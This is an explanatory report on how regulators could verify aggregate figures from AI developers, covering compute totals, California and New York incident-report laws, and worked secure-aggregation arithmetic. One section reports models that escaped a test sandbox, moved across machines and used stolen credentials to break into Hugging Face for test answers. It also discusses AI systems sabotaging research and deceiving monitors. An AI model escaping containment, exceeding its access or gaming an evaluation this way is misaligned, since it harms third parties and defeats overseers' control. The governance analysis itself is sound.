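# Pooled verified claims across AI developers: what a verifier can learn from totals alone

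## What is a pooled claim, and what is it meant to keep secret?

A pooled claim is a checked statement about a group of AI developers that gives no named developer's own figure. Two examples are "The five largest developers together used 10^28 operations for training this year" and "None of them trained a model above the agreed limit." Developers here are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. Each supplies an input, which is a private number or a private yes or no. The verifier, which may be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state, receives the combined answer and some reason to trust it beyond the companies' word. Most experience with such claims comes from other fields, including wage surveys, official statistics and arms control, and applies only partly to AI.

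The input that matters most is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train its models, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Governments have already used it as a trigger for oversight. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an executive order by President Biden whose reporting duties started at 10^26 operations for a single model. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

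This section uses five fictional developers with invented figures to make the arithmetic easier to follow. Their yearly training compute, in units of 10^26 FLOP, is 40 for A, 25 for B, 20 for C, 10 for D and 5 for E. The total is 100 units, or 10^28 FLOP.

### What a single developer's answer gives away

Companies guard these numbers because competitors could learn from them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, reviewed fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. They rated data on compute use as highly sensitive because they show a company's resources relative to its competitors and the productivity of its research. They also note that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing how much compute they use for pre-training, the long first stage of building a model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier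 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, worry that details of how a company divides its compute could alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before the model's release.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also treats declarations of compute use as highly sensitive, and more so than declarations of who owns the compute, because declarations of use would contain model weights and algorithms. A yearly total contains neither, so any argument for keeping it secret has to rest on what rivals could learn from it about a developer's strategy.

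One response is to prove compliance while keeping the data hidden. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed AI chip with an extra processor that produces verifiable statements about what the chip has done. A developer using such chips could show that a training run met a set of requirements without revealing the exact parameters or test results.

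That prevents one kind of leak, through the inspection itself, which has long been a problem in arms control. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a state has to reveal where its military bases are to show that none holds a banned weapon, which makes the bases possible targets in a later war. Similarly, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that inspectors who certify how much compute a data centre holds may also learn what kind of security systems protect it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this trade-off between transparency and security as the main impediment to arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their account to AI and describes the ideal check as one that reveals only whether a state complies. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* repeats the warning but limits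 the analogy to method, because some arms-control agreements rest partly on accepted parity, and an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may not provide that basis.

Even the ideal check reveals something, because whether a developer complied is itself information. Suppose the agreed limit is 30 units and rivals believe that B used between 15 and 60. B then publishes a flawless zero-knowledge proof that it stayed under 30, which shows that the statement is true and reveals nothing else about B's records. Rivals can now rule out two thirds of their range. They know that B trained no 50-unit model this year, and they can set their own budgets and release dates accordingly. A cannot produce the proof, so if the other four developers do, rivals can infer that A exceeded the limit. If there is also a second limit at 20, and B cannot show that it met it, rivals can place B between 20 and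 30. Better cryptography cannot prevent this, because rivals learn it from the statement that B agreed to make.

With a pooled claim, the verifier learns only that the five companies used 100 between them. B's 25 is not disclosed separately, although a total over so few companies can still reveal a good deal. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, potentially in the form of industry-wide aggregates, and they list compute use among the promising candidates. For a different metric, yearly gains in compute efficiency, they say that an aggregate is less sensitive than a company's own number. That seems right, but it is a judgment they did not test.

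### Four kinds of collective fact

A verifier can put several sorts of question to the group. Four of them cover most of what anyone has wanted to know.

| Collective fact | Definition | Answer in the example | A question about AI it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | All inputs added together | 100 | How fast is the group's training compute growing from year to year? |
| Count | The number of developers whose input meets a condition | 3 developers above 15 | At how many developers does a human expert review fewer than half of the changes to the training pipeline? |
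| Maximum | The largest single input | 40 | How much training compute does the biggest user in the group have behind it? |
| Whether anyone crossed a line | Yes if at least one input exceeds a limit, otherwise no | Yes, for a limit of 30 | Did any developer train a model above the agreed limit? |

The sum is useful for checking a cap on a whole industry or country. Aarne and Petrie discuss limits on total FLOP as one way to stop a state from pulling too far ahead of others, and a state with several developers could show that it kept to such a limit by proving their sum. They say the main weakness of such a limit is that algorithms improve, so the same FLOP produces more capability every year. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may define their categories differently, which can make aggregates misleading. For example, if A includes its failed experiments and C leaves them out, it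 is unclear what the total of 100 measures.

A count works when the input is a practice rather than a quantity. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and the question in the table adapts that item. They concede that a developer that admits to little human oversight may attract scrutiny from the public or regulators. With a count, the verifier could learn how common the practice is before any company has to admit to it.

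The maximum in the table, 40, is A's exact figure without A's name, which is why the definition at the start specifies a *named* developer. Anyone who can guess which company trains the most can learn its figure from the maximum.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a closely related verifiable claim, that a particular set of chips has never trained a model above some compute threshold. If those chips are spread over five companies' data centres, this becomes a pooled claim. How much it hides depends on the answer. "Yes, someone exceeded 30" doesn't reveal who it was. "No, nobody exceeded 50" means that A, B, C, D and E each stayed under 50, so a group that complies gets no more secrecy than it would from five separate proofs. Pooling protects a developer only when somebody did cross the threshold, which is when the verifier would most like to know who.

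### Who receives the claim

The same claim can be harmless or revealing depending on whether it goes to the regulator, the rival state, the public or the other developers.

Under current proposals, regulators would see the most, often more than a total. Kolt and colleagues would send descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, including their compute, only to government. They would also share evidence of dangerous capabilities and reports of safety incidents with independent experts and with other developers that contribute their own reports. Charnock and colleagues would similarly give the public high-level summaries and reserve the sensitive detail for regulators or for third parties bound by non-disclosure agreements.

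The total itself may be what a country needs to keep secret from a rival state. If all five developers work in one country, 100 is that country's figure, and pooling hides only how it is divided among the companies. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, distinguishes two fears. States worry that other states will exploit vulnerabilities in their industrial or military systems, while companies worry that competitors will get at the insights behind their advantage. Adding up the figures of one country's companies addresses the companies' fear but not the state's.

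Each developer can learn more from the total than an outsider such as a regulator can, because it also knows its own input. B can subtract its 25 from the total of 100 and learn that its four competitors used 75 between them.

Publication reaches all of these recipients at once, and it could either raise or lower the competitive pressure on developers. Charnock and colleagues fear that if a company is seen to shift much of its compute to internal use, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own automation of AI research. A pooled total that doubled in a year could have the same effect without identifying any company. Aarne and Petrie see a possible benefit in openness, because developers and states that can see their peers keeping to a norm feel less pressure to break it. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on the total, and the group has to agree to publish before it knows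 that total.

The group also cannot be sure that a claim meant for one recipient stays with that recipient, because anyone who holds a piece of information can pass it on. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this the copy problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*.

### Structured transparency and its five parts

Trask and colleagues wrote about sensitive data in general, including medical records and energy meters, but their vocabulary fits pooled claims well. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a prior decision about who should know what, when they should know it and what they may do with it. Secret ballots served this aim long before the term existed, by yielding the count while hiding each vote. A bomb-sniffing dog can similarly show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

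In their scheme a pooled claim is an aggregation flow, in which the party that combines the data also wants to learn something from the result. Such flows used to need a trusted intermediary. The five developers could give their figures to an accountant who announces only the total, but the accountant would see every developer's figures, and someone would have to oversee the accountant. Secure aggregation removes the need for an intermediary by using a protocol that outputs the sum of private inputs without showing any party another party's input. It is a form of secure multi-party computation, which *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) illustrates with voters who jointly compute the outcome of a vote without sharing their individual votes.

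Trask and colleagues split structured transparency into five parts. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, applies the same five to AI. Secure aggregation fully provides the first part, input privacy, which is the ability to process information without seeing it. Both papers compare input privacy to the envelope around a letter. The protocol adds 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5, and each participant sees only its own number and the total.

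Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work backwards from the result to the inputs. Secure aggregation does not provide this, since B's subtraction works equally well whether an accountant or a cryptographic protocol produced the 100. Trask and colleagues name differential privacy as the main tool for output privacy. It adds calibrated random noise to a result, which strictly limits what anyone can infer about a single entry. Privacy also depends on the size of the group. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives aggregate road traffic patterns as an example of low-sensitivity data, but those patterns combine data from a great many drivers, whereas the total here covers only five companies.

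Input verification is assurance that the information entered comes from the right source and has the properties it should have. Basic secure aggregation doesn't provide this. If A enters 20 instead of 40, the protocol still runs normally and outputs 80, and input privacy hides the false entry because nobody may look at it. The general difficulty, which Bluemke and colleagues call the edit problem, is that whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before sending it on. Trask and colleagues think verification is probably unnecessary in their example of household energy meters, because no party has any incentive to corrupt the data, whereas a developer under a compute cap has an obvious incentive to do so.

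The fourth part, output verification, checks whether the agreed computation ran, and ran correctly. How much secure aggregation helps with this depends on the protocol. Simple protocols assume that all participants follow the steps, and stronger ones add checks against those who do not. AI has a small precedent for a related approach. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code and then run it on private data from more than one organisation. Anthropic was the only AI developer among them, so the demonstration did not combine figures from rival developers. The method also depends on secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that run agreed code on data the machine's operator cannot read. Harack considers these probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely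 on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

Flow governance, the last part, is about who has the authority to change the arrangement. Secure multi-party computation gives the chosen parties technical control, because nobody can run a different calculation on the hidden inputs unless enough of them take part. It cannot settle who those parties should be or what they should allow. For example, a group that agreed to report a sum might be asked the following year for the maximum, which would reveal A's figure of 40. The protocol can make that change impossible without A's consent. Whether A should have that veto, or a regulator the power to override it, is a matter for the agreement or the law behind the protocol.

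## Who wants pooled figures from AI developers, and what is pooled already?

California and New York have each passed a law that requires a state office to write a yearly pooled report on serious AI incidents. California's first report is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. Neither law requires pooled figures on compute or spending. The clearest proposal for pooling those figures comes from researchers and is much less detailed than the laws.

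### Four figures that governments could collect

Chan and colleagues divide the work of measuring AI's part in AI research among three groups. Companies would track metrics internally, outside organisations would estimate what they can from public sources, and governments would run confidential reporting, perhaps with pooled totals. The recommendation to governments takes up one row of a table, and the paper does not specify who would add up the figures, how many companies a total would need, or how to keep the inputs private. It does name four metrics as promising candidates and rates each for sensitivity (how much a company would mind disclosing it) and feasibility.

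| Metric | What each developer would record | Sensitivity | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff answers about AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run or releasing a model | High | Low to moderate |
| AI subversion incidents | The number and severity of attempts by AI systems to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging experiments | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
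| Distribution of compute use | FLOP spent on each activity, including pre-training, experiments, internal use and service to customers | High | Moderate to high |
| Capital share of R&D spending | Compute costs as a percentage of all research and development spending | Moderate | High |

Sensitivity alone doesn't explain why Chan and colleagues recommend these four for government reporting. They also give a moderate-to-high sensitivity rating to researcher headcount, defect rates in AI-generated work and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval, but they recommend none of those three. They don't give a reason. The reasons may be that outsiders can already estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, that defect rates take a lot of effort to collect, and that nobody can add up lists of permissions.

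Compute is the easiest of the four to picture as a total, because the companies could sum their FLOP separately for each activity. The activity to watch is internal inference, or running finished models inside the company, for instance as coding or research agents. If internal inference grows faster than compute used to serve customers, AI may be doing more of the research. Comparing the two helps separate automation from ordinary company growth. Outsiders can estimate the split from public spending data, but not in fine detail. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of pre-training compute for the systems it covers.

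A pooled split can still hide a large change at one company. If developer A moves 10 units of compute from customers to its internal research agents while developer B moves 10 units the other way, the group's totals stay the same, even though A may have just automated much of its research. A verifier trying to notice when the first company automates its research could therefore miss it by looking only at totals.

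The capital share has a different problem, because it is a ratio. Suppose A spends $8 billion of its $10 billion research budget on compute, a share of 80%, and E spends $0.5 billion of $1 billion, a share of 50%. The average of the two shares is 65%, but their combined share is $8.5 billion of $11 billion, or about 77%. The combined share better describes where the industry's money goes, but to compute it A and E must each supply two spending figures instead of one percentage. Those figures are probably more sensitive than the percentage, which Chan and colleagues rate as only moderately sensitive because it reveals the basic structure of spending and not specific techniques.

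Counts of subversion incidents are easy to add up, but the total is hard to interpret. Companies would have to agree on what counts, since an AI system that appears to sabotage an experiment may only have misunderstood its instructions. The systems may also try to avoid detection, so the recorded number could be far below the true one. If the group's total rose from 10 to 30 in a year, AI systems might be misbehaving more, or one company might have installed better monitoring. Someone would need each company's figure, not just the total, to see whether the rise came from a single company and ask what had changed there.

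The questions about high-stakes decisions depend most on personal judgment. Staff would report, for example, whether AI generated the options that humans chose from, or whether humans adopted AI's recommendations without significant changes. They would then rate how crucial AI was overall. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may have reputational reasons to play down AI's role.

They give a similar warning about whole companies, which might understate how far automation has gone because they fear government intervention. They suggest that independent third parties could corroborate the results, as some already do for benchmarks, or that companies could hire outside organisations to collect the data under a standard protocol. The second option would also help with the mismatched definitions that make aggregates misleading. Pooling could reduce the temptation to understate, because a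 government that sees only a total cannot single out the company that reported the most automation, but it also makes an understatement harder to spot.

Developers may come to want some of these totals themselves. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 several industry leaders endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. A company that slows down would want to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and a total for training compute would help it find out. CalMatters considers federal regulation unlikely because President Trump wants to speed up development and dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". For now, much of the work of collecting such information in the United States therefore falls to the states.

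### California's yearly incident report

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

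The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk. The law reserves that term for a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in which a model helps to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
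- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- Deception by a model that subverts its developer's controls or monitoring and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Every year the office must send the Legislature and the governor a report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. It must review what developers submit but may choose whether to review reports from the public, so what the total covers depends partly on those choices. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the entry for this duty in the state's register of agency reports, gives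 1 January 2027 as the first due date and listed no filing as of August 2026.

The law defines neither "anonymized" nor "aggregated", and it sets no minimum number of incidents or developers. The office might publish a bare count, a breakdown by type of incident, or perhaps summaries that leave out the companies' names. How much readers can infer will depend on that choice and on what else they know. If the year's only incident were a fatal one that newspapers had already covered, leaving out the company's name would hide very little.

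CalMatters (2025) expected the report to show more clearly how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but pointed out that the public would not learn which models pose the threat. The report might help a legislator quite a lot in deciding whether such incidents are common enough to need a stricter law, but it would not help someone choose which model to use.

SB 53 also requires a second, less noticed pooled report. From the same date, the Attorney General must produce anonymised and aggregated information each year about reports from whistleblowers whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects the employees' confidentiality as well as the developers' secrets. The two reports could act as a rough check on each other. A year with many whistleblower reports and no incidents reported by developers would need explaining, although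 employees can report dangers that have not yet led to an incident.

SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. These summaries are closer than incident reports to what Chan and colleagues want to measure, but the law does not require an aggregated version of them.

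### Incidents that the total would leave out

The legal definition is so narrow that California's count could be zero in a year with serious accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills with their usual safety filters switched off, inside a network whose only link to the internet was a service that fetches software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, because they had inferred that it might hold the test answers.

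KQED concludes that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the duty covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law is a little broader. Its deception category requires no injury and exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. But it is arguable whether the escape involved deception, and a developer that wanted to keep such an incident out of the state's total would have a reasonable case.

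KQED also asks how often models have gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, but the others may have had failures they didn't disclose. A pooled count seems well suited to this question. A company that would not announce a failure alone might agree to add it to an industry total, and legislators would learn something new even from a total of 20 with no companies named. SB 53 would produce that number only if its definition covered such failures.

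California may widen the definition. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and CalMatters gives the recent hackings as an example of what he had in mind. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations, which came out on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The proposals are not yet law. A cap would require some measure of how far AI has taken over AI research, so a regulator might have to collect the metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues, which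 are now only a research interest.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues also argue that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They see SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy, because legislating too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. A pooled report serves that purpose only if it counts the same things every year. If California broadens the definition of a serious incident after the first report, the count will probably jump in the next one. Unless the office publishes figures under both definitions for at least a year, readers won't be able to tell whether the increase came from more dangerous AI or from the broader definition.

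### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's system. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they establish, or have good reason to believe, that it happened. A state office reviews the reports and, from 1 January 2028, must produce a yearly document with anonymised and aggregated information about them. This document has a broader purpose than California's. It must also include recommended changes to the law and any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office must send it to party leaders and the relevant legislative committees as well as the governor.

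Both states let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the state office has approved that rule. In New York, a developer that does this must still send the office copies of its incident reports. California's law has no such requirement, and it explicitly allows the state to approve a federal rule under which California receives no reports. California's total could then fall even if incidents were just as common.

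A developer covered by both laws would report the same incident to both states. If California reports four incidents and New York reports three, the real number could be anything from four to seven. Readers could not find out which, because the two offices have to withhold the names and details needed to match the incidents. The offices could solve this by comparing their records privately, since both laws allow them to pass reports to other parts of government. Illinois has a similar law, according to CalMatters and to Singer and colleagues, and a third total would make the double counting worse.

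In the EU, each company reports its own incidents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises the relevant commitment in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports contain much more than California's form requires, including the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. The authorities could build a detailed pooled report from this material, but the summary does not mention any duty to publish one.

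### Who sees the individual figures

Neither state law uses cryptography to combine the reports, and Chan and colleagues do not propose it either. The Office of Emergency Services and the New York office read every developer's report under that developer's name. Outside government, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has piloted assessments of frontier risk with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator in that position can publish what it found across several companies without attributing each finding, but it has seen the individual results. Because METR names its partners, readers of any pooled finding from that pilot would also know which five companies it covered.

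These arrangements give the companies some output privacy, because the published document leaves out their names, but no input privacy from the body that writes it. Both states instead protect the inputs by law, exempting individual incident reports from public-records requests and limiting which staff may read the reports on internal use.

Those protections have gaps. California's Attorney General and its Office of Emergency Services may forward individual incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security first, but the law doesn't forbid forwarding the reports. In New York, the office may consider such risks but doesn't have to. California's Legislature could therefore receive the anonymised total and, separately, the named reports behind it. A developer that worries mainly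 about rivals and newspapers may find this acceptable, but a foreign developer would have more reason to object if the reports went to the federal government.

Incident reports are hard to handle without a trusted reader. If a model has injured people, the state needs to know within hours or days whose model it was and what went wrong. Secure aggregation could produce the yearly count without showing anyone the individual reports, but the office would still have to read them to respond to the emergency. For compute and capital share, the total may be enough to follow the industry's general direction, and no official has to act on A's compute split the same day. Companies also already track these figures for budgeting, and they are plain numbers, so they are better suited than incidents to a first attempt at computing a total that no single body can break down by company.

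## How can a total be computed without anyone seeing the parts?

A few developers can add up their compute figures without showing them to anyone. They need only random numbers and a private channel between each pair of developers.

### Splitting a number into random pieces

The simplest method is additive secret sharing. Suppose developers A, B and C used 40, 25 and 20 units of training compute this year. They agree to do all sums modulo 1000, keeping only the last three digits, so 2,040 counts as 40. A picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, 512 and 731, then chooses a third, 797, that brings the sum to 2,040. It keeps the first number, sends the second to B and the third to C. B and C split their figures in the same way.

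| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Sum (last three digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 512 | 731 | 797 | 40 |
| B's figure | 300 | 900 | 825 | 25 |
| C's figure | 610 | 45 | 365 | 20 |
| Column sum | 422 | 676 | 987 | 85 |

Each developer adds up the pieces in its own column and announces the result. Anyone can then add 422, 676 and 987 to get 2,085, which counts as 85. This is the right answer because a table's grand total is the same whether you add by rows or by columns.

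B and C together hold two of the pieces of A's number, 731 and 797, which add up to 528 after dropping the thousands. If A's figure is 40, the missing piece is 512, and if it is 400, the missing piece is 872. Every figure from 0 to 999 matches exactly one missing piece, and because A split its number at random, all thousand pieces are equally likely. The two pieces therefore contain no information about A's figure, so a faster computer wouldn't help B and C find it.

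Once A announces its column sum, B and C can work out A's figure. They subtract the pieces they sent to A, 300 and 610, from 422 and get 512, the piece they were missing. But they could have found A's figure more easily by subtracting their own 25 and 20 from the total of 85. If all five developers take part, and B, C and D pool everything they know, they learn that A and E used 45 units together. They could have worked that out from the total of 100, and they can't learn from the protocol how the 45 divides. So as long as each developer holds a piece of every number and follows the steps, a coalition learns nothing from the protocol that it couldn't work out from the published total and its own figures.

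A developer that doesn't follow the steps can still mislead the others. If C waits until A and B have announced 422 and 676, it can work out the true total and announce 977 instead of 987, so the others believe the total is 75. The developers can make this harder by first publishing commitments, cryptographic values that hide each developer's column sum and prevent it from being changed later. C then can't base its lie on the total. It can still commit to a false column sum, but that has the same effect as entering a false figure, which no method of addition prevents.

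The group must also choose a modulus larger than any possible total. If the five developers' combined compute grew to 1,060 units, the scheme above would return 60. Because every piece is necessary, any developer can block the result by staying silent, though everyone would see which one did.

### Masks that cancel

Secret sharing requires a message between every pair of participants for every number. That adds little work for five companies, but Google wanted to combine updates to AI models from thousands of phones, and each update could contain millions of numbers. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol in which each phone sends one masked update to a central server, which can recover only the sum.

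Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, or mask, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Suppose A, B and C hold 40, 25 and 20. A and B agree on 317, A and C on 604, and B and C on 158. A adds both of its masks to 40 and sends 961. B subtracts 317 from 25 and adds 158 to get −134, then adds 1,000 to stay in the range from 0 to 999 and sends 866. C subtracts both of its masks from 20, also adds 1,000, and sends 258. The server adds the three numbers to get 2,085 and drops the thousands, which leaves the true total of 85 because each mask was added once and subtracted once.

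If C agrees on its masks and then drops out, the masks don't cancel. The server adds 961 and 866 and gets 827, although A and B used a total of only 65. The difference of 762 comes from C's two masks. The server could ask A and B for those masks, but on a phone network A or B might drop out next, and the repairs could go on for many rounds. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each participant split the key used to generate its masks into pieces beforehand and give the pieces to the others. They use Shamir's secret sharing, which lets the group set how many pieces are needed to rebuild the key. If the threshold is four out of five, for example, any four pieces are enough, and three reveal nothing about the key.

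This repair can expose C's figure if C was only slow. Suppose its 258 arrives just after the server has rebuilt C's masks. The server adds back 762 and gets C's figure, 20. A dishonest server could get the same result by falsely claiming that C had dropped out. To prevent this, each participant adds a second mask that it shares with no partner, and splits this mask among the others too. C might add 475 and send 733 instead of 258. If C drops out, the others help the server remove C's pair masks, and if C stays in, they help it remove the second mask, but they never do both. If C's message arrives late, the server can only get from 733 to 495, which is C's figure plus the second mask.

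The threshold determines how many colluding participants the scheme can tolerate. Participants on their own learn nothing about each other from the messages, so the risk is that some collude with the server. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest a threshold just above two thirds of the group, which protects against a dishonest server working with slightly less than a third of the participants and allows the same number to drop out. For five developers, that means one colluder and one dropout. More generally, they require twice the threshold to exceed the number of participants plus the number of colluders. With five developers and a threshold of four, this allows two colluders, because 8 is more than 5 + 2. A threshold of three would let two developers drop out, but the scheme would no longer be safe if even one helped the server.

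Later schemes face a similar trade-off. The scheme in *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) protects against T colluders among N participants and tolerates up to N − T − 1 dropouts in its last phase. With five developers, protecting against each additional colluder therefore reduces the number of dropouts it can tolerate by one.

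A pool of AI companies may not need to tolerate dropouts. *FederBoost* (2020), a scheme for organisations that train models together, assumes that large organisations won't drop out halfway, which makes the masking much simpler. A pool checking a compute cap also has a reason not to tolerate dropouts, because a total that leaves out developer A is nearly useless. The group could let the run fail when anyone is missing and restart it when they return.

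A dishonest server is also easier to deal with when the participants are five companies rather than phones. If phones can't recognise each other, a server could pose as every participant except A and collect all the pieces of A's keys. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a registry of verified keys. Five companies could instead exchange keys at a meeting.

### Counts, maxima and the cost of comparing

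Sums are easy to compute because each holder can add its own pieces without communicating with the others. Multiplication is harder. To multiply A's number by B's, the group has to multiply each of A's three pieces by each of B's three. In six of the nine products, the two pieces belong to different holders, who have to exchange further masked messages to compute the product without revealing their pieces to each other.

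Comparing two hidden numbers takes many such multiplications. A common approach converts both numbers into binary digits, which also stay hidden, and works through them from the leading digit down until they differ. Numbers below 1,000 have up to ten binary digits. Finding the maximum of five figures takes at least four comparisons, and the group has to keep each outcome hidden, or the developers would learn how they rank against each other.

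A count sometimes avoids this. To count the developers that used more than 15 units, the group could have each one check its own figure and enter 1 or 0, then add up the answers. But nothing would guarantee that those answers match the figures that went into the sum. C could enter 20 for the sum and 0 for the count. If the verifier wants both results to come from the same inputs, the protocol itself has to compare each hidden figure with 15.

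Sums are enough to answer some questions that seem to require comparing developers' figures. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, point out that two rounds of secure addition can produce a Herfindahl index, a standard measure of how concentrated a market is. The first round gives the developers' total, 100. Each developer then divides its figure by 100 and squares the result, and the second round adds these squares. The index is 0.275, close to the 0.25 that four equal companies would produce. A verifier who wants to know whether one company is growing much larger than the rest could track this index instead of asking for the maximum, which would reveal A's exact figure.

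With so few participants, computing time barely matters. In Bonawitz and colleagues' tests, an ordinary workstation acting as the server took about two seconds to add up lists of 100,000 numbers from 500 participants, and about a minute when a tenth of them dropped out. Five developers would each submit one number, or perhaps a dozen. Bestavros, Lapets and Varia (2017) report in *User-centric Distributed Solutions for Privacy-preserving Analytics* that even general-purpose tools that can handle comparisons take seconds to minutes on small datasets. They helped to build a system for pooling wage data in Boston and found that "human time dominates computing time". Employers needed several days to submit their figures, and the discussions with executives, lawyers and city officials that shaped the system lasted nearly two years.

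That experience suggests another reason to prefer sums. The Boston team rejected the most powerful methods and chose the simplest one that would do the job, because company lawyers had to understand it before they would agree to take part. An AI company's lawyers could check the three-column table above with a calculator, but they would have to rely largely on their cryptographers to tell them that a secure comparison works.

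### Whom the developers have to trust

The three main ways for a group to compute a total are to send the figures to a trusted body, to load them into a secure enclave, and to run a multi-party protocol such as secret sharing or masking.

| Design | Who could see A's figure | What A relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted body | Its staff, and anyone who breaks into its systems | The body's honesty, security and arithmetic |
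| Secure enclave | Nobody, if the hardware works | The chip maker, the service that checks the chip, and A's own review of the code |
| Multi-party protocol | Nobody, unless enough participants collude | The other participants not colluding, and A's own software |

A trusted body is the oldest arrangement and often the best. It can ask A why its figure has halved since last year, which nobody could do if the figure were hidden. But because the body sees everyone's figures, someone has to oversee it, which Bluemke and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. It may also not want the job. In Boston, the organisers of the wage study had enlisted a major local university to run it, but neither the university nor anyone else would accept liability if the raw data leaked.

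With an enclave, the developers trust a machine instead of an institution. Each would encrypt its figure and send it to the enclave, which would release the total and erase the rest. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes OpenMined's pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its private ones, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset in place of its confidential tests. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of both. The two organisations reviewed and signed the code, sent the real files to the enclave over an encrypted channel, and shut the enclave down once the researcher had the result.

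All of this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The file transfers and the test itself took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot evaluated one model and pooled nothing, but it showed that an AI developer and a government body can agree on a joint computation. Adding five numbers would take only a few lines of code, which should make the review quicker, but agreeing on what the numbers include could take much longer than half an hour.

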